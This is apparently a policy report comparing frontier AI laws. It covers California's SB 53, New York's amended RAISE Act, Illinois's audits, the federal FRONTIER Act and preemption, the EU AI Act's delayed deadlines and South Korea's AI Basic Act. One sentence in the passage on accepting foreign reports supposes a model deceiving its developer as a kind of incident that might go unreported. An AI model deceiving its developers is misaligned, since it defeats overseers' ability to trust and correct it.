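| Common reporting format | The questionnaire for the G7's Hiroshima process | Rewriting the same facts for each government | Freedom to choose its own questions |
| International code | The Seoul commitments | Conflicting expectations | Speed, and any term that other parties reject |

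### How far an equivalence clause reaches

California's equivalence clause is narrow. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules on incident reports. The federal rules must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then comply with California's reporting rules by telling the office that it will follow the federal ones and doing so.

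The clause covers only incident reporting. The developer must still publish its framework and transparency reports, and send California its summaries of risks from internal use. Foreign rules don't qualify, so a report to the EU's AI Office wouldn't count.

California keeps some control over developers that choose the federal rules. A developer that breaks those rules also violates state law, even if the rules come from an otherwise voluntary guidance document. The office must also revoke a designation once the federal rules no longer meet the conditions. But a federal regime can qualify without requiring any report to California, so the state might not learn of an incident. New York adopted the clause and closed this gap. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer using the federal route to send New York a copy of each report at the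 same time. Every equivalence clause should include this requirement, since it adds almost no work for the developer. Congress has passed no frontier law, so neither state yet has an obvious federal regime to designate.

A national law could accept foreign reports in the same way. Suppose Britain required developers to report a stolen model within five days. A developer that had signed the EU Code could send Britain the report it was already writing for the EU. But the Code would not require a report if a model deceived its developer without causing a breach or other harm, so Britain should decide separately for each kind of incident whether to accept foreign reports. If it accepted California's rules for every incident, it would not be told about a theft until someone was hurt.

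### Standards, formats and codes

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework, but doesn't name any that it must follow. The EU AI Act gives standards more force by presuming that a company that follows a harmonised European standard (one written at the Commission's request) meets the duties the standard covers. Developers of systemic-risk models can rely on the Code of Practice until such a standard exists. Standards take years to write, and companies supply many of the engineers who write them, so a small country will have little influence over them unless it can send its own experts.

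California also has a looser clause for its definitions. When the state's technology department recommends updates to them, it must follow any definition in federal law that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. A national law could likewise require its regulator to match a major foreign definition or publish a reason for departing from it.

The best-known common format is an OECD questionnaire, opened in February 2025, in which companies explain how they apply the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 agreed the code in October 2023 through its Hiroshima process. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare companies on the same questions, which is hard when each company organises its framework in its own way. However, the questionnaire is voluntary and covers much besides severe risk, such as labelling AI-generated content. A law could accept the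 answers as part of a safety framework, but it would still need its own questions about capability thresholds and the security of weights.

Incident forms are easier to standardise. California and New York ask for the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A foreign regulator could start its own form with those four items and add further questions after them. Governments would still need a safe way to exchange the completed forms. Keshav Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulation.

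An international code can contain promises that legislatures have been unwilling to enact. The Seoul commitments include a pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks. CSIS considers Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos consistent with that pledge, but points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to do so. Nor could any authority compel compliance with the G20 compact that Burnham proposes.

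### How New York came to copy California

New York did not set out to match California. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, over three months before Newsom signed SB 53. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the Senate vote was nearly unanimous.

New York's governor has unusual power over a bill at this stage. She can wait months before asking legislators to send it to her, and can refuse to sign unless they promise "chapter amendments", which rewrite the new law the following year. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that Governor Hochul uses them often. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* says the bill would have died if she had done nothing by the end of 2025.

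In early December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with California's text, almost word for word. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her version contained no duty to report incidents. This report was probably wrong, because Dayen described a 15-day deadline like California's in The American Prospect. The proposal opened ten days of negotiation. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes a source who said the governor's message was "Take it or leave it."

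Industry had lobbied hard against the bill. Lapowsky reported that a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. The week of the proposal, a campaign fund financed by the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor. Opponents of the bill had held fundraisers for Hochul, but so had Bores, whose event raised $250,000. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions, and the timing alone doesn't prove that they did.

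The federal government was another source of pressure. President Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December, partly on the ground that they formed a patchwork, and that complaint is harder to make about two laws with the same text.

Legislators won some changes to Hochul's proposal, and she signed the bill on 19 December. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), she objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The sponsors introduced the agreed amendment on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The table compares the original bill with the final law, using the text of the amendment, Lapowsky's report, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

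| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Spent over $100 million on training compute | Earn over $500 million a year |
| Models distilled from frontier models | Covered | No special rule |
| Number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of severe harm | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
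| Report on each new model | Not required | Required |
| Point at which an incident becomes reportable | Demonstrable evidence of increased risk | In most cases, actual harm |
| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| State body in charge | Homeland security and emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
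| Registration and fees | None | Registration at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |

Cooley also lists yearly audits and a whistleblower section among the provisions that the amendment removed, but it seems to have used an earlier draft. Legislators had dropped the audits before the June vote, and the New York State Senate text of the bill they passed has no section heading about employees.

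New York's law still goes further than California's in three respects. Its reporting deadline is shorter, though Hochul had wanted to extend it to 15 days. It has a dedicated office that can require further reports and publications, and it makes large developers pay for that office. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000. A company that doesn't register can be fined $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a business of that size.

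Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the office, called DIGIT, in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, DIGIT opened registration and the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). DIGIT can make rules, so the two states' requirements could diverge again. Hochul has already said that New York might look into requiring an AI "kill switch", though DIGIT would probably need new legislation to impose one.

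### Which changes made compliance easier

The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the amendment, and its representative Julie Samuels said alignment would "help create a de facto national standard" (Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*). This is a good argument for some of the changes. A developer can now assess its model once and publish one framework for both states, because they define catastrophic risk identically and ask for the same ten topics.

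Other changes did little or nothing for compatibility. A lower maximum fine saves no money for a company that obeys the law. The largest developers would have had duties under either coverage test, so the switch to a revenue test mainly helped companies that had spent heavily on training but earned little. Removing the release ban spared developers a separate legal judgement about each model, but a company could have complied with both the ban and California's law.

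The reporting rule is a less obvious loss. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) counts the 72-hour deadline among the legislators' successes, and it is much better than 15 days. But New York accepted California's narrower definition of an incident. Under the June bill, a developer would probably have had to report stolen weights as soon as the theft clearly increased the risk of serious harm, whereas the final law lets it wait until the theft injures someone.

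California's definition was a compromise. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 records that legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. New York adopted the resulting definition without having taken part in negotiating it.

Copying also brings in details that don't fit. New York's legislature declared that AI could help New Yorkers with "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a phrase from California's findings. A copied cross-reference could matter in court. California exempts summaries of internal-use risks from public-records requests by referring to the section that requires them. New York moved that requirement to a different section but kept the equivalent of California's reference, so its exemption now points to the wrong section. A judge would probably read it as the legislature intended, but drafters who copy a law should check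 every cross-reference.

### Why the laws converged

*The new frontier* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls New York's amendment a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", a phrase adapted from Bradford's Brussels effect, in which one jurisdiction's rules spread to others. Newsom had encouraged this when he signed SB 53, describing it as a blueprint for other states.

CSIS prefers to explain the wider similarity between American and European rules as "coevolution", in which the same people and companies shaped several laws at once. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 supplied the 10^26 threshold that most state bills use, and it was a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the Code and the expert report behind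 SB 53. The same developers lobbied in each place, and many of the same campaign groups took part, some of which shared funders.

The dates and wording suggest that each explanation fits a different stage. Before California had a frontier law, New York's legislature had passed a bill that set a 10^26 threshold and required published safety plans and incident reports. Shared influences explain that better than SB 53 does, although the sponsors may also have borrowed from the vetoed SB 1047. But the 2026 amendment to New York's law mentions California's wildfires, which only copying would explain. CSIS also allows for copying, suggesting that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which RAISE and a Massachusetts bill moved quickly towards it.

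Coevolution explains the similarities between US and European laws better than copying does. Both require frameworks, risk assessments and safeguards, but they use different thresholds and cover different harms, which would be unlikely if either had copied the other. CSIS's list of people who worked on several laws shows that they had the opportunity to spread ideas, but it doesn't trace particular clauses to them.

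A country without a law can therefore gain influence most easily early on, by sending experts to help draft codes and standards before it has a statute of its own. Once a large jurisdiction has enacted a text, companies will press other governments to use the same one. CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were absent from the process, so countries there that copy the result will adopt choices they had no part in making.

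### Whether matching means settling for the weakest version

One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling. CSIS also describes the measures with the widest support as a minimum common denominator. New York's experience mostly supports this, since the state dropped its release ban, cut its maximum fines by nine-tenths and gave up its earlier trigger for incident reports.

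Lapowsky adds that a copy is largely redundant, because the same companies already have the same duties in California. The main gain would be a second attorney general able to enforce them. This objection is weaker for a foreign government, which can't enforce California's law and has no right to see California's incident reports. Even an exact copy would give it powers and information it lacks.

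The reply to the critics is that a modest law is better than none. "The optimal version is one that exists," Bores said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He was comparing a state law with a federal one that Congress had failed to pass, but the point also applies to his own bill, which Hochul could have killed by leaving it unsigned. More ambitious plans can stall, as they did in Britain, which went years without a statute.

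Nobody can know whether she would have let the bill die. Within ten days of making an apparently final offer, she accepted the 72-hour deadline and a new office, so the legislators may have had more leverage than they thought. According to Andrews, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final law. Their support made it easier to sign, but it also suggests that the law required little they weren't already prepared to do.

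Illinois has since used California's definitions in a stronger law that adds yearly audits, so the common text hasn't been a ceiling in every respect. But none of the three states bans the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, and on that point the critics have been right so far.

Illinois's method is better for a national drafter. The law should match other jurisdictions in whatever a developer must calculate or write, such as training compute, the definition of catastrophic risk and the contents of a framework. Fines, powers to act and the duty to report a theft can follow the country's own needs, because differences there create little duplicate work. If Britain copied California's ten framework topics and added a duty to report stolen weights within 72 hours, a developer could reuse its existing framework and add only a reporting procedure.

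## Deciding what a national law does to state laws

In a federal country, a national frontier AI law must either coexist with regional laws or replace them. The United States is the main example, because three states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has argued over whether to override them.

### Four options and one example

Suppose Congress passes a frontier law on 1 July 2027 that requires safety frameworks and incident reports but no audits. Illinois's yearly audits are due to begin on 1 January 2028. The table shows what would happen to the Illinois audits under each option.

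| Option | What the national law provides | Illinois's audits |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | States may not require more than the national law does | Illinois can't enforce them |
| Floor | States may require more | They go ahead |
| Temporary pause | States may not enforce their own rules for three years | They can't start until July 2030 |
| No preemption | Nothing about state law | They probably go ahead, but a developer could challenge them |

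A floor and no preemption look alike but could lead to different results in court. American judges can set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one, even if Congress never mentioned the states. A developer could argue that Congress left out audits on purpose and that Illinois, by requiring them, was obstructing Congress's plan. A floor clause would defeat most such arguments, so a drafter who wants states to stay free to require more should include one.

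The EU faced the same choice with its member states and mostly chose a ceiling. The AI Act stops them from restricting the development or sale of AI systems, except where the Act allows such restrictions. France, for example, probably couldn't add its own audit requirement for general-purpose models.

### From a moratorium to a court challenge

The first American attempt at preemption included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

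Later that month, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding (CSIS). In November, Republicans in Congress tried again to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They wanted to use the annual defence bill but gave up on that too (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

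President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created an AI litigation task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

One argument the order suggested is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument will be hard to win against a frontier law. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers elsewhere raise almost all the pork sold there. Like the pork ban, California's frontier law applies the same rules to in-state and out-of-state businesses. Developers might do better by arguing that compulsory publication violates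 their freedom of speech.

No court appears to have blocked any of the three frontier laws, and New York and Illinois completed theirs after the order. The threat to funding may still discourage states that haven't legislated.

In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal AI law. According to CSIS, the short, seven-part document called for light national rules that would preempt both existing and future state laws. It left Congress to write the law's duties.

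### The two House bills

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Besides rules for frontier AI, the draft covers subjects such as workforce training and AI literacy, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. In July they put a revised version of the frontier rules into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill has three sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page.

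| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with heavier duties | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Highest tier | None | "Very large": over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Every six months, on compliance and on whether safeguards are adequate | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; continuing review of adequacy for very large ones |
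| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | No section on them |
| State laws it would override | Laws specifically regulating model development | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date |

Both bills use California's 10^26 threshold and require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They improve on the state laws by making the theft of model weights reportable even if nobody is hurt.

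Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. A company that faithfully followed a weak plan could therefore fail the review. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the Act the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves technical standards to these organisations rather than fixing them in law.

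They would apply a less reassuring standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model could pass, although many people would consider that chance far too high.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company uses only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million a day. Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a model on that ground, so developers would have the defined process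 that Anthropic lacked in June.

In November 2026 Trahan proposed revisions that would make the federal law a floor and add corrective orders. The bill lets the Secretary issue an emergency order only when a catastrophe is imminent, so corrective orders could let officials act sooner if they found poor security or a badly designed test.

Other federal proposals are less developed, and the SAFE AI Act is still an outline. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The effect of any of these plans on the states would depend on its exact wording, and the wording of the House bills has already caused confusion.

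### What the House bills would override

The June draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban covers all AI models, although the draft's safety duties apply only to frontier models. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on publishing summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office also said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws.

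The draft would not preempt state laws on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment. SB 53 requires a transparency report at deployment, so California could argue that this duty survives. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the state frontier laws at all, which contradicts the sponsors' explanation. To avoid such disputes, a preemption clause should name the statutes it is meant to displace.

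The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to three subjects, a change that Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The bill would leave states free to protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases. It would probably also leave California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections in place.

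The narrower clause still has problems. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A state could argue that "new" means duties created after the act passes, which would spare SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, but a court might give more weight to the act's text.

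The FRONTIER Act's preemption also covers more companies than its federal duties do. SB 53 requires a frontier developer that earned $600 million last year but spent only $800 million on AI over three years to publish a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, that developer would not count as large, so it would have no federal duty to write a framework, and states could no longer require one. The same problem would arise with a dangerous model trained below 10^26 FLOP.

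Timing creates another gap. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the act passed on 1 July 2027, California might immediately lose the power to enforce its own framework requirement, while the federal requirement would not begin until July 2028.

Both bills would also preempt state law through a provision that is easy to miss because it is outside the section on state laws. It would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could prove wilful misconduct. A victim's family could not sue a verifier under state negligence law, however careless the review had been. This protection might persuade more firms to enter a risky market, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

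In return, both bills would let a state attorney general choose to receive reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalties are up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day breach could cost a developer $30 million, while California's law might allow a fine of only $1 million.

### The case for one national rule

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Audit requirements could create such a patchwork. If five states copied Illinois's audit requirement but each required its own $3 million report, a developer would pay $15 million a year for five audits of the same framework.

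Contradictory rules would be worse than duplicated ones. For example, one state might require developers to give outside testers a version of a model without safeguards, while another might ban them from sharing that version. The current frontier laws don't conflict like this. Congress could prevent most of the duplication by making every state accept the same audit report, while leaving states free to add other duties.

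A second argument concerns competition with China. The findings in the June draft describe AI development as a matter of "international competitiveness" that needs uniform federal oversight. But competition is a better argument for light rules than for uniform ones. The state laws mostly require documents that leading developers already write, so the laws are unlikely to slow those developers much. The argument would be stronger if a state could halt training or block releases, but of these laws and bills, only the FRONTIER Act would create that power.

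The argument from interstate commerce is more persuasive. A developer can't easily train a separate model for Illinois, so Illinois legislators can affect products used across the country by people who never voted for them. The federal government also has classified knowledge and a testing centre, while New York's new office has only begun to hire staff. These are good reasons to give the federal government the main responsibility for testing models and stopping dangerous ones, but they aren't reasons to stop states from receiving incident reports.

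### The case for leaving states free

States can try out rules before Congress adopts them. CSIS calls them "laboratories of democracy" and argues that their experience should inform a federal law. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for this, since its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's and its yearly compliance audit resembles the one Illinois's legislature had approved two months earlier. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress might not have had either law to borrow from.

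State laws also provide some protection while Congress fails to act. California's law already applies, and Congress has not passed an equivalent. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms. That danger depends partly on how long the ceiling lasts. AI could change greatly in three years, and a permanent ceiling would leave states dependent on Congress to update the rules.

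The June draft's three-year limit reduces this danger, but its frontier duties would expire along with the preemption. If Congress did nothing, the federal requirements for frameworks and audits would end, and the state laws would probably become enforceable again, because preemption usually suspends a law without repealing it. Companies would then have to return to rules that nobody had applied or updated for three years.

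Finally, state laws put pressure on Congress. Companies that dislike dealing with several legislatures have a reason to support a national law, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) noted in August that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for one. The terms of federal proposals have also improved. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them, while the 2026 bills offered audits and, in July, emergency powers. State laws are only part of the reason, because the release of Mythos and the export directive also made Washington more worried about frontier models. But a moratorium would have removed one of the industry's main reasons to bargain.

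### Whether the state laws form a patchwork

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is currently weak for frontier developers, because one framework can satisfy all three. The main additional cost is Illinois's audit, which a company needs only once a year.

The laws could still drift apart through New York's rule-making or new statutes, such as one proposed in Michigan that would require audits. Supporters of preemption could reasonably argue that Congress should limit future differences before they become expensive, but doing so wouldn't require canceling rules that already match.

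States have also introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, most of them on subjects other than frontier models, such as chatbots and deepfakes. A business that uses AI in hiring or customer service is much more likely to face these rules than a frontier law. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of them alone, so it would do little for the businesses with the strongest complaint about the patchwork.

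The similarity of the state laws also weakens the case against preemption. If a federal law imposed the same duties, the public would initially lose little protection. The main loss would be the states' freedom to go further, as Illinois did with audits. The value of that freedom depends on how strong the federal law is and how often Congress is likely to update it.

A sensible compromise would stop states from requiring a second version of something the national law already requires, such as a framework or an incident form. This limit would cover a company only once the equivalent national duty had taken effect for that company. States could still add duties that the national law lacked, and their attorneys general could enforce the national rules. In the opening example, Illinois would keep its audit requirement. If Congress later required equally strong audits, a developer could send Illinois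 a copy of the federal report.

Other federations could avoid much of this dispute by deciding who will regulate frontier AI before their states or provinces pass laws on it. Governments can agree more easily when none of them has to give up a law already in force.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will choose which bills reach a vote, which makes another broad moratorium unlikely and gives Trahan's revisions a better chance of being considered than under Republican control.

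The elections did not give Democrats the power to write the law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president can veto anything that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A strong frontier law would therefore need either Trump's signature or the support of many Republicans.

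In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible but does not expect the patchwork of state laws to end. Both outcomes are plausible because each side wants something that only a federal law can provide. The White House wants preemption, and supporters of stronger regulation want a power to stop dangerous models, which no state frontier law contains.

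Without a federal deal, the state laws will stay in force, so their supporters have less reason to accept a weak federal bill, and the White House has more reason to offer stronger duties in exchange for preemption. Democrats could also attach frontier rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents are usually reluctant to veto.

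## Setting start dates and keeping the law current

Legislators who agree on the contents of a frontier AI law still have to choose when each duty begins. They also need a faster way to update the law than amending it, because a developer can release several new models in the time it takes to pass an amendment.

### What the waiting time is for

Before a law applies, companies need time to write the required documents and change how they test their models. The regulator has to hire staff, set up a secure way to receive incident reports, and publish guidance on unclear points such as how to count training compute. Some laws also depend on technical standards that outside bodies have yet to write.

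The table shows the number of days from signature to the start of the main duties, and to the first day the authorities could fine a developer. South Korea's count starts from official publication on 21 January 2025 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025).

| Law | Signed or published | Main duties begin | Days to duties | Days to possible fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 94 | 94 |
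| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 179 | 179 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 366 | At least 731 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 378 | 378 |
| EU, general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 415 | 780 |

California's law took effect 94 days after the governor signed it because most new statutes there begin on the following 1 January, not because legislators chose that interval with frontier developers in mind. The short wait was workable because the largest developers already had safety frameworks and the state already had an attorney general to enforce the law. New York had to create and staff a new office, and its legislators were still rewriting the act after Governor Hochul signed it. Companies there had 280 days' notice of the final text.

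A long wait before a law takes effect doesn't help companies much if the detailed instructions arrive only at the end. The EU Code of Practice was due on 2 May 2025 under the AI Act, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 69 days late and only 23 days before the duties it explains began. South Korea's 366-day wait had a similar problem. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* reports that the government issued a draft decree in September 2025 and promised a final version and further guidelines by December. In *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, published the day before the law took effect, Yoo (2026) complained that the government had not released key decrees and guidelines in advance.

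A statute could instead start a duty six months after the regulator publishes its guidance, or on a fixed date if that comes sooner. Without the fixed date, a slow or reluctant regulator could postpone the duty indefinitely by publishing nothing.

### How far models move in the meantime

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and Claude Fable 5 383 days later, on 9 June 2026, a gap almost exactly as long as New York's waiting time. Anthropic also released several improved versions of Opus in between. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 by June 2026. Even during California's 94-day wait, Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

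A one-year wait therefore lasts about as long as a full model generation, but it affects some duties more than others. A safety framework describes how a company works, so it stays useful when one model replaces another. A transparency report covers a single model, so New York will never receive one for a model released in 2026 and not substantially modified afterwards. The public loses little from this, because California already requires the same report. It loses more from the delay in incident reporting, because California keeps incident reports confidential.

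The EU gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, but by then they will have replaced most of those models. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, missed the cutoff by five days. Extra time for old models makes sense where compliance would mean retraining them, but not for incident reporting, which a developer can begin at once for every model it offers.

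### Why Europe's timetable slipped

The Commission kept to its start date for general-purpose models even though the Code was late, but it was more flexible about the duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the AI Act, proposed on 19 November 2025 to postpone those duties. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

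Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* records that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun. Companies had good reason to expect the delay, since the European Parliament had backed its own version by 569 votes to 45, but they couldn't rely on it. Companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that ignored the deadline faced no consequences. If delays like this happen often, companies will stop preparing for deadlines.

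The start dates for the frontier duties did not change, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The official reason for the delay was that guidance and technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. European standards bodies were due to deliver the standards in spring 2025. The choice of which duties to postpone supports this explanation, because makers of high-risk systems were waiting for those standards, while frontier developers could already use the Code. But a long delay was still avoidable, because the AI Act allows the Commission to write substitute specifications itself.

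Industry lobbying probably helps explain why the EU chose to delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems, but no pause for general-purpose models.

There is less evidence that American trade pressure was the main cause. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. But the duties on general-purpose models fall mainly on American companies, so a concession to Washington would probably have postponed those first. Still, nobody outside the negotiations can rule out that American pressure made the Commission more willing to loosen the Act in general.

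The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin once standards were ready, with a latest possible date for each group. Parliament preferred fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law adopted the proposal's latest dates, listed in CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, as the fixed dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties can no longer begin early if the standards are ready sooner.

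Even a firm date doesn't guarantee enforcement. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that member states can in practice enforce the rules left to them only once they have set up their national authorities. The Commission enforces the frontier duties itself, but it is short of staff. Lawfare cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the 36 in its evaluation unit when its enforcement powers began.

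### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It mainly promotes the AI industry, but it also has rules for high-impact uses, AI-generated content and the most advanced systems. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the rules for the most advanced systems a world first. That isn't quite right, because the EU's duties for the most advanced models had already applied for more than five months and California's law for three weeks.

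Yoon 윤 (2026) explains in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* that a system falls under the advanced rules only if it was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses a serious risk to fundamental rights. Its developer must then identify, assess and reduce the risks and keep monitoring the system.

In January the government believed that no model in the world met all three conditions. Yet CSIS's list of models above 10^26 FLOP includes three that were already on the market in 2025. Either the government didn't accept outside estimates of training compute, or it thought those models failed one of the other conditions. The second possibility would be a warning to drafters, because a vague extra condition can leave a law that looks as broad as California's covering no models.

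The Act applies to foreign companies. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a company without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative if it has at least a million daily users in South Korea or if its revenue exceeds either of two thresholds.

For at least the first year, however, the government is generally not investigating or fining anyone, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended result as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

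South Korea's suspension of fines makes almost no difference to a frontier developer. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in 13 seconds. Suspending investigations matters more, because a regulator learns what companies are doing by asking for documents. A year of questions without fines would have shown South Korea which parts of its law were unclear. A better grace period would postpone fines for honest mistakes and let the regulator ask questions from the first day.

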